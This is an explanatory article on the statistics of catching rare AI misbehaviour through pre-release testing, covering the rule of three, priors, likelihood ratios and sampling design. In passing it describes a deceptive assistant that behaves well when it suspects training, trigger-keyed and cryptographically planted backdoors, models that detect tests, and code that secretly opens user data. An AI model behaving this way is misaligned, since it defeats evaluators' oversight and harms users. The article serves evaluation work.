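# Detecting rare, randomized misbehaviour in AI models by testing, and the statistical limits of doing so

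## What is rare, randomized misbehaviour, and why can testing miss it?

Rare, randomized misbehaviour is harmful or forbidden behaviour that an AI model shows in only a small share of its uses, at moments that neither users nor testers can predict. Developers normally test a model before release by giving it hundreds or thousands of inputs and checking its outputs. If the misbehaviour occurs once in ten thousand uses, a test of that size will probably contain no example of it, while a product with millions of users will produce many. Engineers who certify aircraft software and nuclear shutdown systems have worked on the same problem for decades, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

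### A coding assistant that passes its tests

A coding assistant might, on average once in 10,000 uses, write code that secretly gives outsiders access to the user's data. Such output is a *defection*, which means any output or action that the tester would count as serious misbehaviour, whether or not the model intends it. If the developer ran 1,000 tests, they would contain 0.1 defections on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. If the developer found nothing wrong and released the assistant, and customers then used it a million times, they would get about 100 defections.

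Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a similar assistant that, if bad, defects 1% of the time. It faces 1,000 tests and is then used 10,000 times. They start with a 50% chance that the assistant is bad. If it passes every test, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000, because a 1% defector would almost never pass them all. If a bad assistant instead defected 0.01% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 47.5%. Used a million times, this second assistant would do the same expected harm as the first, with 100 defections on average after release, but 1,000 clean tests would provide almost no evidence about whether it is bad.

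One in 10,000 is a realistic rate of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, they counted disallowed content about non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies, and disallowed violent content in 13.7. These counts come from an automated grader applied to a filtered subset of consumer chats. They cover forbidden text rather than sabotaged code, so they do not give a rate for coding assistants, but they show that a released model can misbehave about this often. Rarer failures matter too. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Some other industries already require failure rates as low as one in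 10,000. Some nuclear protection systems, for example, may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times they are needed, a requirement that Littlewood and Strigini (2000) call relatively modest in *Software Reliability and Dependability*.

The failures that survive testing are rare partly because developers who fix each fault as it appears tend to remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with records from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The parallel with language models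 is loose, because engineers cannot remove a model's faults one at a time. But retraining a model against the misbehaviour found in tests also tends to remove frequent misbehaviour first.

### Policy, judge and distribution

A model's *policy* is the rule that takes it from an input to an output. A language model's policy is usually probabilistic, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible answer and the model draws one according to those probabilities. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines inputs and outputs broadly. An input can be a prompt, a task or the state of a computer system, and an output can be a single reply or the complete log of an agent's session.

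A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, must then decide whether the output counts as a defection. The simplest calculations assume that the judge makes no mistakes, but real judges are much less accurate. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a security company's study of a Chinese model, a language model graded the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a human had also scored. That 9% error rate is 900 times the defection rate of the coding assistant above. With such a judge, false alarms and missed defections could easily obscure the true number of defections.

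Two probabilities are easy to confuse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use *elicitation probability* for a single fixed input: the share of sampled answers to it that show the behaviour in question. Write it e(x) for an input x. The *defection rate*, p, is the chance of defection on one input drawn from a stated distribution, which makes it the average of e(x) over that distribution:

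p = Σ D(x) · e(x),

where D(x) is the probability of meeting input x. The same p can arise in very different ways. If every input has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, then p is 0.0001. It is also 0.0001 if one input in 10,000 produces a defection every time and the rest never do, or if 1% of inputs produce one 1% of the time.

Because p is an average over inputs, it is defined only for a particular mix of inputs. The *test distribution* is the mix that the tester uses, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix that the model meets after release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. The car's policy is the same in both settings, but its failure rate may differ. Even if the two distributions matched perfectly, the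 model would meet far more inputs in deployment than in testing. Jones and colleagues observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service receive billions a day. The coding assistant has this problem of scale, because its tests resemble its uses but are too few.

### Where the rarity comes from

The most familiar source of randomness is the sampling of the answer. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or a piece of one, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 sampling settings each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how readily a model departs from its most probable continuation.) Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the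 prompts changed verdict at least once among refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict, which Larsen attributes to small irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors and to noise in the judge. With 20 answers per prompt, the smallest non-zero rate the experiment could register for any one prompt was 5%, so it shows that sampling can change the verdict but provides little evidence about events at one in 10,000.

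Misbehaviour can also be rare because the model misbehaves when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*, and few inputs do. CrowdStrike found a weak example in the coding model DeepSeek-R1. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with and without irrelevant context, such as who the code was for. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such context, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The example is weak because neither rate is low and the trigger only shifted the odds. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have left it with negative associations for certain words. Even so, the code's security depended partly on a feature that testers would be unlikely to vary when testing coding skill.

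The remaining source is a fixed rule based on features of the input, which gives the same result each time for a given input but looks random from one input to the next. Littlewood and Strigini explain that ordinary software fails this way. A program that fails once on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but its failures in use look random because nobody knows which inputs will come next or where the faults lie. Srivastava gives a mathematical version, in which a hash function scrambles each input into a number between 0 and 1, and the model defects if that number falls below a small threshold, say 0.0001. For a tester who does not know the function, the model has the same 0.0001 chance of defecting on every new input, whatever the earlier answers were. Choosing the next question cleverly therefore does not help, and 1,000 different questions have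 at most a 10% chance of hitting a defection.

This is a construction for proving a limit, and Srivastava does not report finding it in a trained model. A deliberately planted rule can be even harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier could alter a classifier, such as a bank's program for approving loans, so that a customer who can only query it has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

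Rare triggers and fixed rules are both forms of *input-keyed defection*, in which features of the input determine whether the model defects. To compare them with sampling chance, imagine three assistants that each defect in a third of their answers, a rate high enough to show up in a few rows. A tester gives each assistant the same six prompts four times, and D marks a defection.

| Prompt | Chance in sampling | Trigger: "payroll" | Fixed rule |
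|---|---|---|---|
| Sort this list | ok, D, ok, ok | ok, ok, ok, ok | ok, ok, ok, ok |
| Sort this list, please | D, ok, ok, D | ok, ok, ok, ok | D, D, D, D |
| Parse this date | ok, ok, D, ok | ok, ok, ok, ok | ok, ok, ok, ok |
| Parse this date for payroll | ok, D, ok, ok | D, D, D, D | ok, ok, ok, ok |
| Rename this file | ok, D, D, ok | ok, ok, ok, ok | D, D, D, D |
| Rename this file for payroll | D, ok, ok, ok | D, D, D, D | ok, ok, ok, ok |

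A tester who keeps repeating "Parse this date" catches the sampling assistant on the third attempt but will never catch the other two. If the tester repeats "Rename this file" instead, the fixed-rule assistant seems to defect all the time. A tester who asks each prompt only once sees the first answer in every cell, which gives two defections in six for all three assistants, so the counts alone cannot separate them. The prompts might help separate them. Both prompts that made the trigger assistant defect mention payroll, which is worth following up, while "Sort this list, please" and "Rename this file" have nothing obvious in common. If the test set had no payroll prompts, the trigger assistant would pass every test.

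Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, distinguishes breadth (testing many prompts) from depth (repeating each prompt many times), and argues that safety benchmarks have neglected depth by asking each prompt only once or a few times. The method treats every repeat as an independent trial, so multiplying the measured failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures in service. Broadwater presents independence as a practical approximation, since conditions on a shared server could make answers resemble one another. The approximation is reasonable when misbehaviour depends on sampling chance, but it fails for a strictly input-keyed model, which misbehaves either on every repeat of a prompt or on none.

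### Accident and intent

The discussion so far applies whatever causes the assistant to defect. Kovařík and colleagues list several reasons why an assistant might write vulnerable code, some accidental and some deliberate: lack of skill, a bug, goals that diverged from the developer's during training, or sabotage by an outsider who tampered with the training data. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the difference with an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything that causes large-scale harm. An honest assistant might do so by mistake, while a deceptive one would behave well whenever it suspected that it was in training, but would probably misjudge the situation occasionally and so reveal itself at some very low rate.

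The Alignment Research Center expects the deceptive assistant's rate to be much higher than the other, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to take by accident. That is plausible for building a doomsday device but much less so for writing insecure code, which DeepSeek-R1 did in about a fifth of its answers with no trigger present. Testing could not detect one deliberate security hole in 10,000 answers among 1,900 accidental ones unless the judge could tell the two kinds apart.

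*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reported in 2026 that frontier models, the most capable available, can deliberately take an action at a very low target rate when instructed to. This shows that they have the capability, but it is not evidence that any model misbehaves this way.

The chance of n clean tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, depends only on the rate of misbehaviour, p, and the number of independent tests, so it is the same whether the misbehaviour is accidental or deliberate. An assistant that deliberately defects in one use out of 10,000, both in the laboratory and in service, is as likely to pass as one with a bug that appears at the same rate. The calculation fails if a model reacts to testing, which can happen even if the model has no intent of its own. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which people at the company had deliberately programmed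 to detect an emissions test and switch to a cleaner mode until it was over. Emissions in the test therefore differed from emissions on the road, and more tests of the same kind would only have measured the test emissions more precisely.

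## How many clean tests are needed to rule out a given rate?

If the tests are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the judge makes no mistakes and the model does not react to testing, then n tests catch at least one defection with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of defection on each test. Butler and Finelli derived the same expression in 1993 for programs that control aircraft and reactors, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Similar tests usually provide less information than the same number of independent tests, so in practice a tester will often need more than this formula suggests.

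### The rule of three

To rule out a rate p, a tester first chooses an acceptable risk α of missing it, often 5%. The number of tests must then be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is no more than α. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For the coding assistant that defects once in 10,000 uses, the developer needs 29,956 clean tests instead of 1,000. This is ln 0.05 (−2.9957) divided by ln 0.9999 (−0.000100005), rounded up.

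When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the formula at 95% confidence simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Equivalently, after n clean tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the defection rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, and at 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

| Defection rate | Clean tests needed, 95% | Clean tests needed, 99% | Chance that 1,000 tests catch it |
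|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 0.1% |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more tests, but ruling out a rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many.

The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell its main example. A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye had been given to 167 patients with no such reaction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new dye's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which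 is twelve times the old dye's known rate. If the two dyes were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

For the coding assistant, 1,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of misbehaviour. An assistant with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one test. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed before testing. An assistant with a rate of 0.3% would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million uses.

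Developers usually care about the number of defections after release. To be 95% confident that N uses will produce fewer than one defection on average, a developer must rule out a rate of 1/N, which takes about 3N clean tests. To be equally confident that the chance of any defection in those N uses is below 5%, the developer needs about 58N. For a million uses, the two targets require about 3 million and 58 million clean tests.

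### Aircraft, cars and language models

Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They added that fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

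Driverless cars raise the same difficulty at a less extreme rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would have to drive autonomous cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

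Measuring a rate takes far more testing than ruling one out. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true value requires about 96 observed failures, which is (1.96/0.2)². At the rate of deaths from human driving, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 32 times the failure-free distance. Measuring the coding assistant's rate with the same precision would take about 960,000 tests.

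Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. Butler and Finelli also showed that the testing time depends on the number of inputs, so a system that receives few inputs in service and runs quickly in tests needs little testing time. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. Running 30,000 tests is fairly cheap for an assistant that answers short questions, but not for an agent that works for a day on each task.

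Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on their 1993 paper and note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and about the judge, meaning whatever decides if an output is correct, then become more important. If the judge notices only a share s of defections, the tester sees them at rate s·p instead of p, so the required number of tests becomes 3/(s·p). A judge that misses half of defections doubles the number of tests needed. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would also produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests, and someone would have to check each one.

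Evaluators sometimes test the steps of a task when testing the whole task is too expensive. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that consist of milestones in a fixed order, such as an agent acquiring its own computing resources. The evaluator starts the agent several times from a prepared state before each milestone and records whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluator can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

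The difference arises because an agent that must start again after a failure needs four successes in a row. If each step succeeds with a small probability p, that agent's chance of finishing in B attempts is roughly B·p⁴, whereas the chance for an agent that keeps its progress is roughly (B·p)⁴/24. By comparison, 40 clean attempts at the whole task would rule out only success rates above about 9% per run. The saving relies on the assumption, which the test cannot check, that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever it has done so far.

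### When some tests fail

A tester who sees a few defections needs a different bound. When the tester sees none, the usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, has zero width and is useless. The medical article *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that researchers with this problem often reported no interval.

The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, works for any count. If k of n tests showed a defection, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer defections would have exactly a 5% chance:

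Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains on the left, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for 520 clean prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

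For small rates, the upper bound is about 4.7/n after one defection, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A developer who wanted to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 and saw one defection would need about 47,400 tests in total, instead of the 30,000 needed with no defections. After one defection in 1,000 tests, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The coding assistant's true rate, 0.01%, lies near the lower end.

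The bound applies only to the unit the tester counted, such as prompts or responses. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response that was worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the interval does not apply to the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences.

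### Stopping when the results look good

These bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer plans 29,956 tests to rule out a defection rate of one in 10,000, sees one defection, and decides to continue to 47,400 tests, where one defection would still be acceptable. If a second turns up, the developer continues to 63,000. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is exactly one in 10,000. The chance that such a model passes at least one check is 7.6% for the first two and 9.4% for all three. A developer willing to keep extending the test forever would be certain to pass the model eventually.

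The standard remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that hold at every sample size at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on experiments on the internal workings of neural networks, constructs a simple one by dividing the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, with 6δ/(π²n²) allowed at the nth. These amounts add up to δ, so the tester can check the results after every test and stop at any time.

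Generic versions of this remedy require a very large number of tests when the event is rare. The construction in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 and doesn't make use of the fact that a rare event varies little. With 5% error, it would need about 2.4 billion clean tests to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a tighter version to decide whether a model makes false statements too often, but it would still need about 350 million clean tests to rule out the same rate. Neither paper is aimed at rates this low.

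A tester who plans only a few checks can do much better by using exact bounds and dividing the allowed error among the checks. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error at each of two checks, the assistant passes if it has no defections in the first 36,900 tests, or only one in 55,700. The first check needs 23% more tests than it would if it were the only one.

Li and colleagues use a confidence sequence to bound a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next test will reveal a failure the tester has not seen before. Testing stops when this bound falls below a chosen threshold. They prove that the method limits the probability of stopping too early, and they extend it to cheap, imperfect judges such as another language model. Other tools use cautious stopping rules without a guarantee. The software package in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends an evaluation once the estimate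 has settled, but if a model's estimated success rate is under 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. This gives rare successes more time to appear.

If the developer retrains the model after finding a defection, the earlier tests lose much of their value because they were run on a different model. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about repairs to ordinary software in 1993. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they saw a long run without failure as the only way to gain confidence that it had not.

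### Starting from a prior belief

Confidence bounds do not give the probability that the next million uses will be clean. Bayesian statistics does, but it needs a *prior*, which is a set of probabilities for the possible defection rates before testing. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability density of the rate becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying by (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that N further uses are clean at that rate, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

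(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

When the number of future uses, N, is about the same as the number of clean tests, n, the chance of no defection is about one half. After 1,000 clean tests, the coding assistant has an even chance of completing another 1,000 uses without a defection, a 9% chance of completing 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of completing a million. For a 95% chance over a million uses, the developer would need about 19 million clean tests.

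Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should give even odds that the program will last another t₀ hours, so even odds of lasting a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of observation first. The formula also applies to a developer's track record. With N = 1 it becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), so if a developer's last eight models had all been safe, the ninth would be safe with probability 9/10. That probability is far too low to replace testing, even if one accepts that the ninth model is like the others.

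The uniform prior is a strange starting point because it assigns a 50% probability to the assistant defecting in more than half of all uses. Winkler and colleagues point out that other supposedly neutral priors give very different answers when tests have found no failures. The next table shows how much the choice of prior matters for the coding assistant, with the same 1,000 clean tests in all four rows.

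| Belief before testing | Chance that the next million uses are clean |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys prior (a standard choice with extra weight near 0 and 1) | 3.2% |
| Even odds: the rate is zero, or it is 1 in 10,000 | 52.5% |
| Even odds: the rate is zero, or any rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 99.9% |

The last two rows both start with a 50% chance that the assistant is perfectly safe, and differ only in how often an unsafe assistant would defect. If its rate could be anything, an unsafe assistant would very probably defect often and fail the tests, so passing them is strong evidence of safety. An assistant that defects once in 10,000 uses would usually pass, so passing is only weak evidence against that rate. The answer therefore depends mostly on how likely rare defection was before testing, which 1,000 clean tests cannot establish.

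Littlewood and Strigini give examples in which passing a test adds almost nothing, so an observer needs a strong prior to conclude that a program is reliable enough. Suppose a program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the program meets this requirement must have believed before the test that it had a 45.8% chance of lasting that long. With the other priors they try, the figure is closer to 50%.

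Some prior knowledge is legitimate, however, and ignoring it can be as misleading as inventing it. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation because nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions, which justify some confidence before the first mile. The contributor still thinks that strong claims are hard to prove. Winkler and colleagues include prior knowledge in their calculation for the new dye. They assume that its risk is probably similar to the old dye's and has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, this gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three. That prior is reasonable for a new drug in a familiar family, but for a new kind of language model it is much harder to decide which earlier systems to base the prior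 on.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that its failure rate is below a particular number. In the table, that would justify putting some weight on a rate of zero. The argument is weaker for a language model, which usually gives some probability to a vast number of answers, including bad ones. The weight on zero would then have to represent rates too small to matter, and the developer would need a reason to believe the model's rate is that low.

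Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as if it were an estimate. One author's daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that figure gave a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder. Using the average false-positive rate that followed from a prior based on expert advice gave a 5.3% chance. Similarly, if an AI tester's judge flagged an output after 13,000 without a false alarm, using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate could make the flag seem less likely to be correct than it was.

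### How much a clean record changes the odds

The prior and the test results can be kept apart. (The odds that a model is unsafe after testing equal the odds before testing multiplied by the likelihood ratio.) Kaur compares a high defection rate, p, with an acceptable one, r·p, where r is less than 1. For n clean tests the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − r·p)]ⁿ.

A value near 1 means the record provides almost no evidence, and a value near 0 means it strongly favours the lower rate. Kaur usually sets r to one half, because 50% is the reduction safety reports most often claim.

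Testing 520 prompts does little to distinguish a defection rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, whether the tests show no defections or one. If all 520 are clean, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would give the higher rate a 43% chance. A single defection would raise the ratio to 1.54 and that chance to 61%.

At higher rates, a clean record can provide more evidence than a defection. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single defection in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because the tester would expect about five defections at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Kaur calculates that, for 520 prompts and a lower rate half the higher one, a clean record provides more evidence than one defection when the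 higher rate is above about 0.13%, and less when it is below.

Kaur then asks what a tester can achieve with a limited budget. Let τ be the likelihood ratio that the tester wants to reach and N the largest affordable number of tests. The lowest rate at which a clean record can reach τ is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N · (1 − r)).

With 100,000 tests, a target of one half and r = 0.5, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the higher rate is below that, 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds that the model has it. The coding assistant, at one in 10,000, is above the boundary, so its developer could halve the odds with 13,862 clean tests and divide them by ten with 46,049. However, the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examines has only 2,100 items.

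The target likelihood ratio should depend on what is at stake, and Kaur derives it by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. If an unsafe release is L times as harmful as a delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, the tester should release the model only when the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L·O). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay therefore needs a ratio of at most 0.01. For a misbehaviour rate of one in 10,000, that requires 92,097 clean tests.

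These figures depend heavily on the choice of r. If the developer compares one in 10,000 with a rate of practically zero, the regulator's requirement falls to about 46,050 clean tests, and a single defection would be close to decisive, provided the judge was right. In Kaur's main comparison, a defection can at most double the odds, because the higher rate is only twice the lower one. The ratio of 1.54 is small because the two rates are close, so it does not show that one observed defection is generally weak evidence.

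The boundary also depends on the number of tests. With a million tests it would be ten times lower, and Kaur shows that a procedure better at separating safe models from unsafe ones could get below it with far fewer trials. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar correction in 2011, after other authors had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, how much confidence its users require, and how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

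## What counts as one independent test?

A developer who wants 10,000 tests of the coding assistant could collect 10,000 different prompts, or write 100 prompts and sample 100 answers to each. The sample-size formula assumes that tests are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. If the assistant's defections depend on the prompt, 10,000 answers to 100 prompts may provide no more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, or even 100.

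### Fresh inputs and repeated answers

Suppose one input in 1,000 is risky, and the assistant defects in 10% of its answers to risky inputs and never on the others. Its defection rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, as before. A tester who samples one answer to each of 10,000 fresh inputs has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 63%, of seeing at least one defection.

A tester who samples 100 answers to each of 100 inputs will almost certainly catch any risky input among them, because the chance of getting 100 clean answers to a risky input is only about 1 in 38,000. But the chance that the 100 inputs include a risky one is only about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and sampling more answers to the same inputs cannot raise it. Both designs produce one defection on average, but with repeated answers the tester usually sees none and occasionally sees about ten from the same input.

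Fresh inputs are never worse for detection if every answer costs the same. Suppose the tester draws m inputs and samples k answers to each. The chance of a clean record is

(E[(1 − e(x))ᵏ])ᵐ,

where e(x) is the elicitation probability of input x and E is the average over the test distribution. With the same number of answers to fresh inputs, the chance is (1 − p)ᵐᵏ, where p is the average of e(x). For k of 2 or more, (1 − e)ᵏ is a convex function of e, which means that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

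E[(1 − e(x))ᵏ] ≥ (1 − p)ᵏ.

Raising both sides to the power m shows that repeated answers are at least as likely as fresh inputs to miss the defection. The two probabilities are equal only if k is 1 or every input has the same elicitation probability. For example, if half of all inputs have an elicitation probability of 0 and half have 0.2, two answers to one input are both clean with probability (1 + 0.64)/2, or 0.82. Single answers to two fresh inputs are both clean with probability 0.9², or 0.81.

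Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the same inequality in *When More Sampling Hurts* for reasoning models that try a problem many times, where the event is a correct answer. They add that the loss grows as success rates vary more between problems. The table applies this to three assistants that all defect once in 10,000 uses. Each row uses 10,000 answers, and each cell gives the chance of seeing at least one defection.

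| Inputs × answers to each | Every input: 0.01% of answers | 1 input in 1,000: 10% of answers | 1 input in 10,000: every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 5,000 × 2 | 63% | 61% | 39% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 63% | 48% | 9.5% |
| 100 × 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 × 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The last column shows fully input-keyed defection, where e(x) is always 0 or 1. In that case (1 − e)ᵏ equals 1 − e for every k, so repeating an input adds nothing. To have a 95% chance of catching this assistant, a developer who samples 100 answers per input needs about 3 million answers, whereas 30,000 are enough if each answer uses a new input.

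Real models seem to fall between the extremes, often nearer the input-keyed one. In Larsen's refusal experiment, most prompts got the same verdict every time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Both experiments measured common outcomes at particular temperature settings, so they do not show how strongly a one-in-10,000 defection would depend on the input.

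Repetition is also an inefficient way to measure an average score with a fixed number of model calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of using the same number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on more questions and then, once the questions ran out, on new wordings of the prompt.

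### When repetition pays

The argument for fresh inputs assumes that they are free. A realistic input for a coding agent may need a working software project and a way to check the result, which can cost far more than one more answer. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per input that gives the most precise average score for a given budget:

R* = √[(within-input variance / between-input variance) × (cost of an input / cost of an answer)].

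On their benchmark, the variance ratio was about 0.28. Repeated runs were therefore worthwhile only when adding a problem took more than about 3.5 times the resources of generating one answer, and five runs per problem were optimal only when it took about 88 times.

A tester looking for a single defection can make a similar calculation. If a new input costs as much as 100 answers, the cheapest way to catch the assistant that defects in 10% of its answers to one input in 1,000 is to collect 25 answers per input. Collecting only one answer per input would cost about 7.5 times as much for the same chance of detection. If the assistant is fully input-keyed, the extra 24 answers are useless, but they raise the cost by only 24%. When inputs are this expensive, some repetition is a cheap precaution for a tester who does not know which kind of assistant it is.

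Sampling more answers to the same inputs soon stops helping, though. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers. Resampling reduces only the sampling part. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to every question removes a third of the variance, and even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds.

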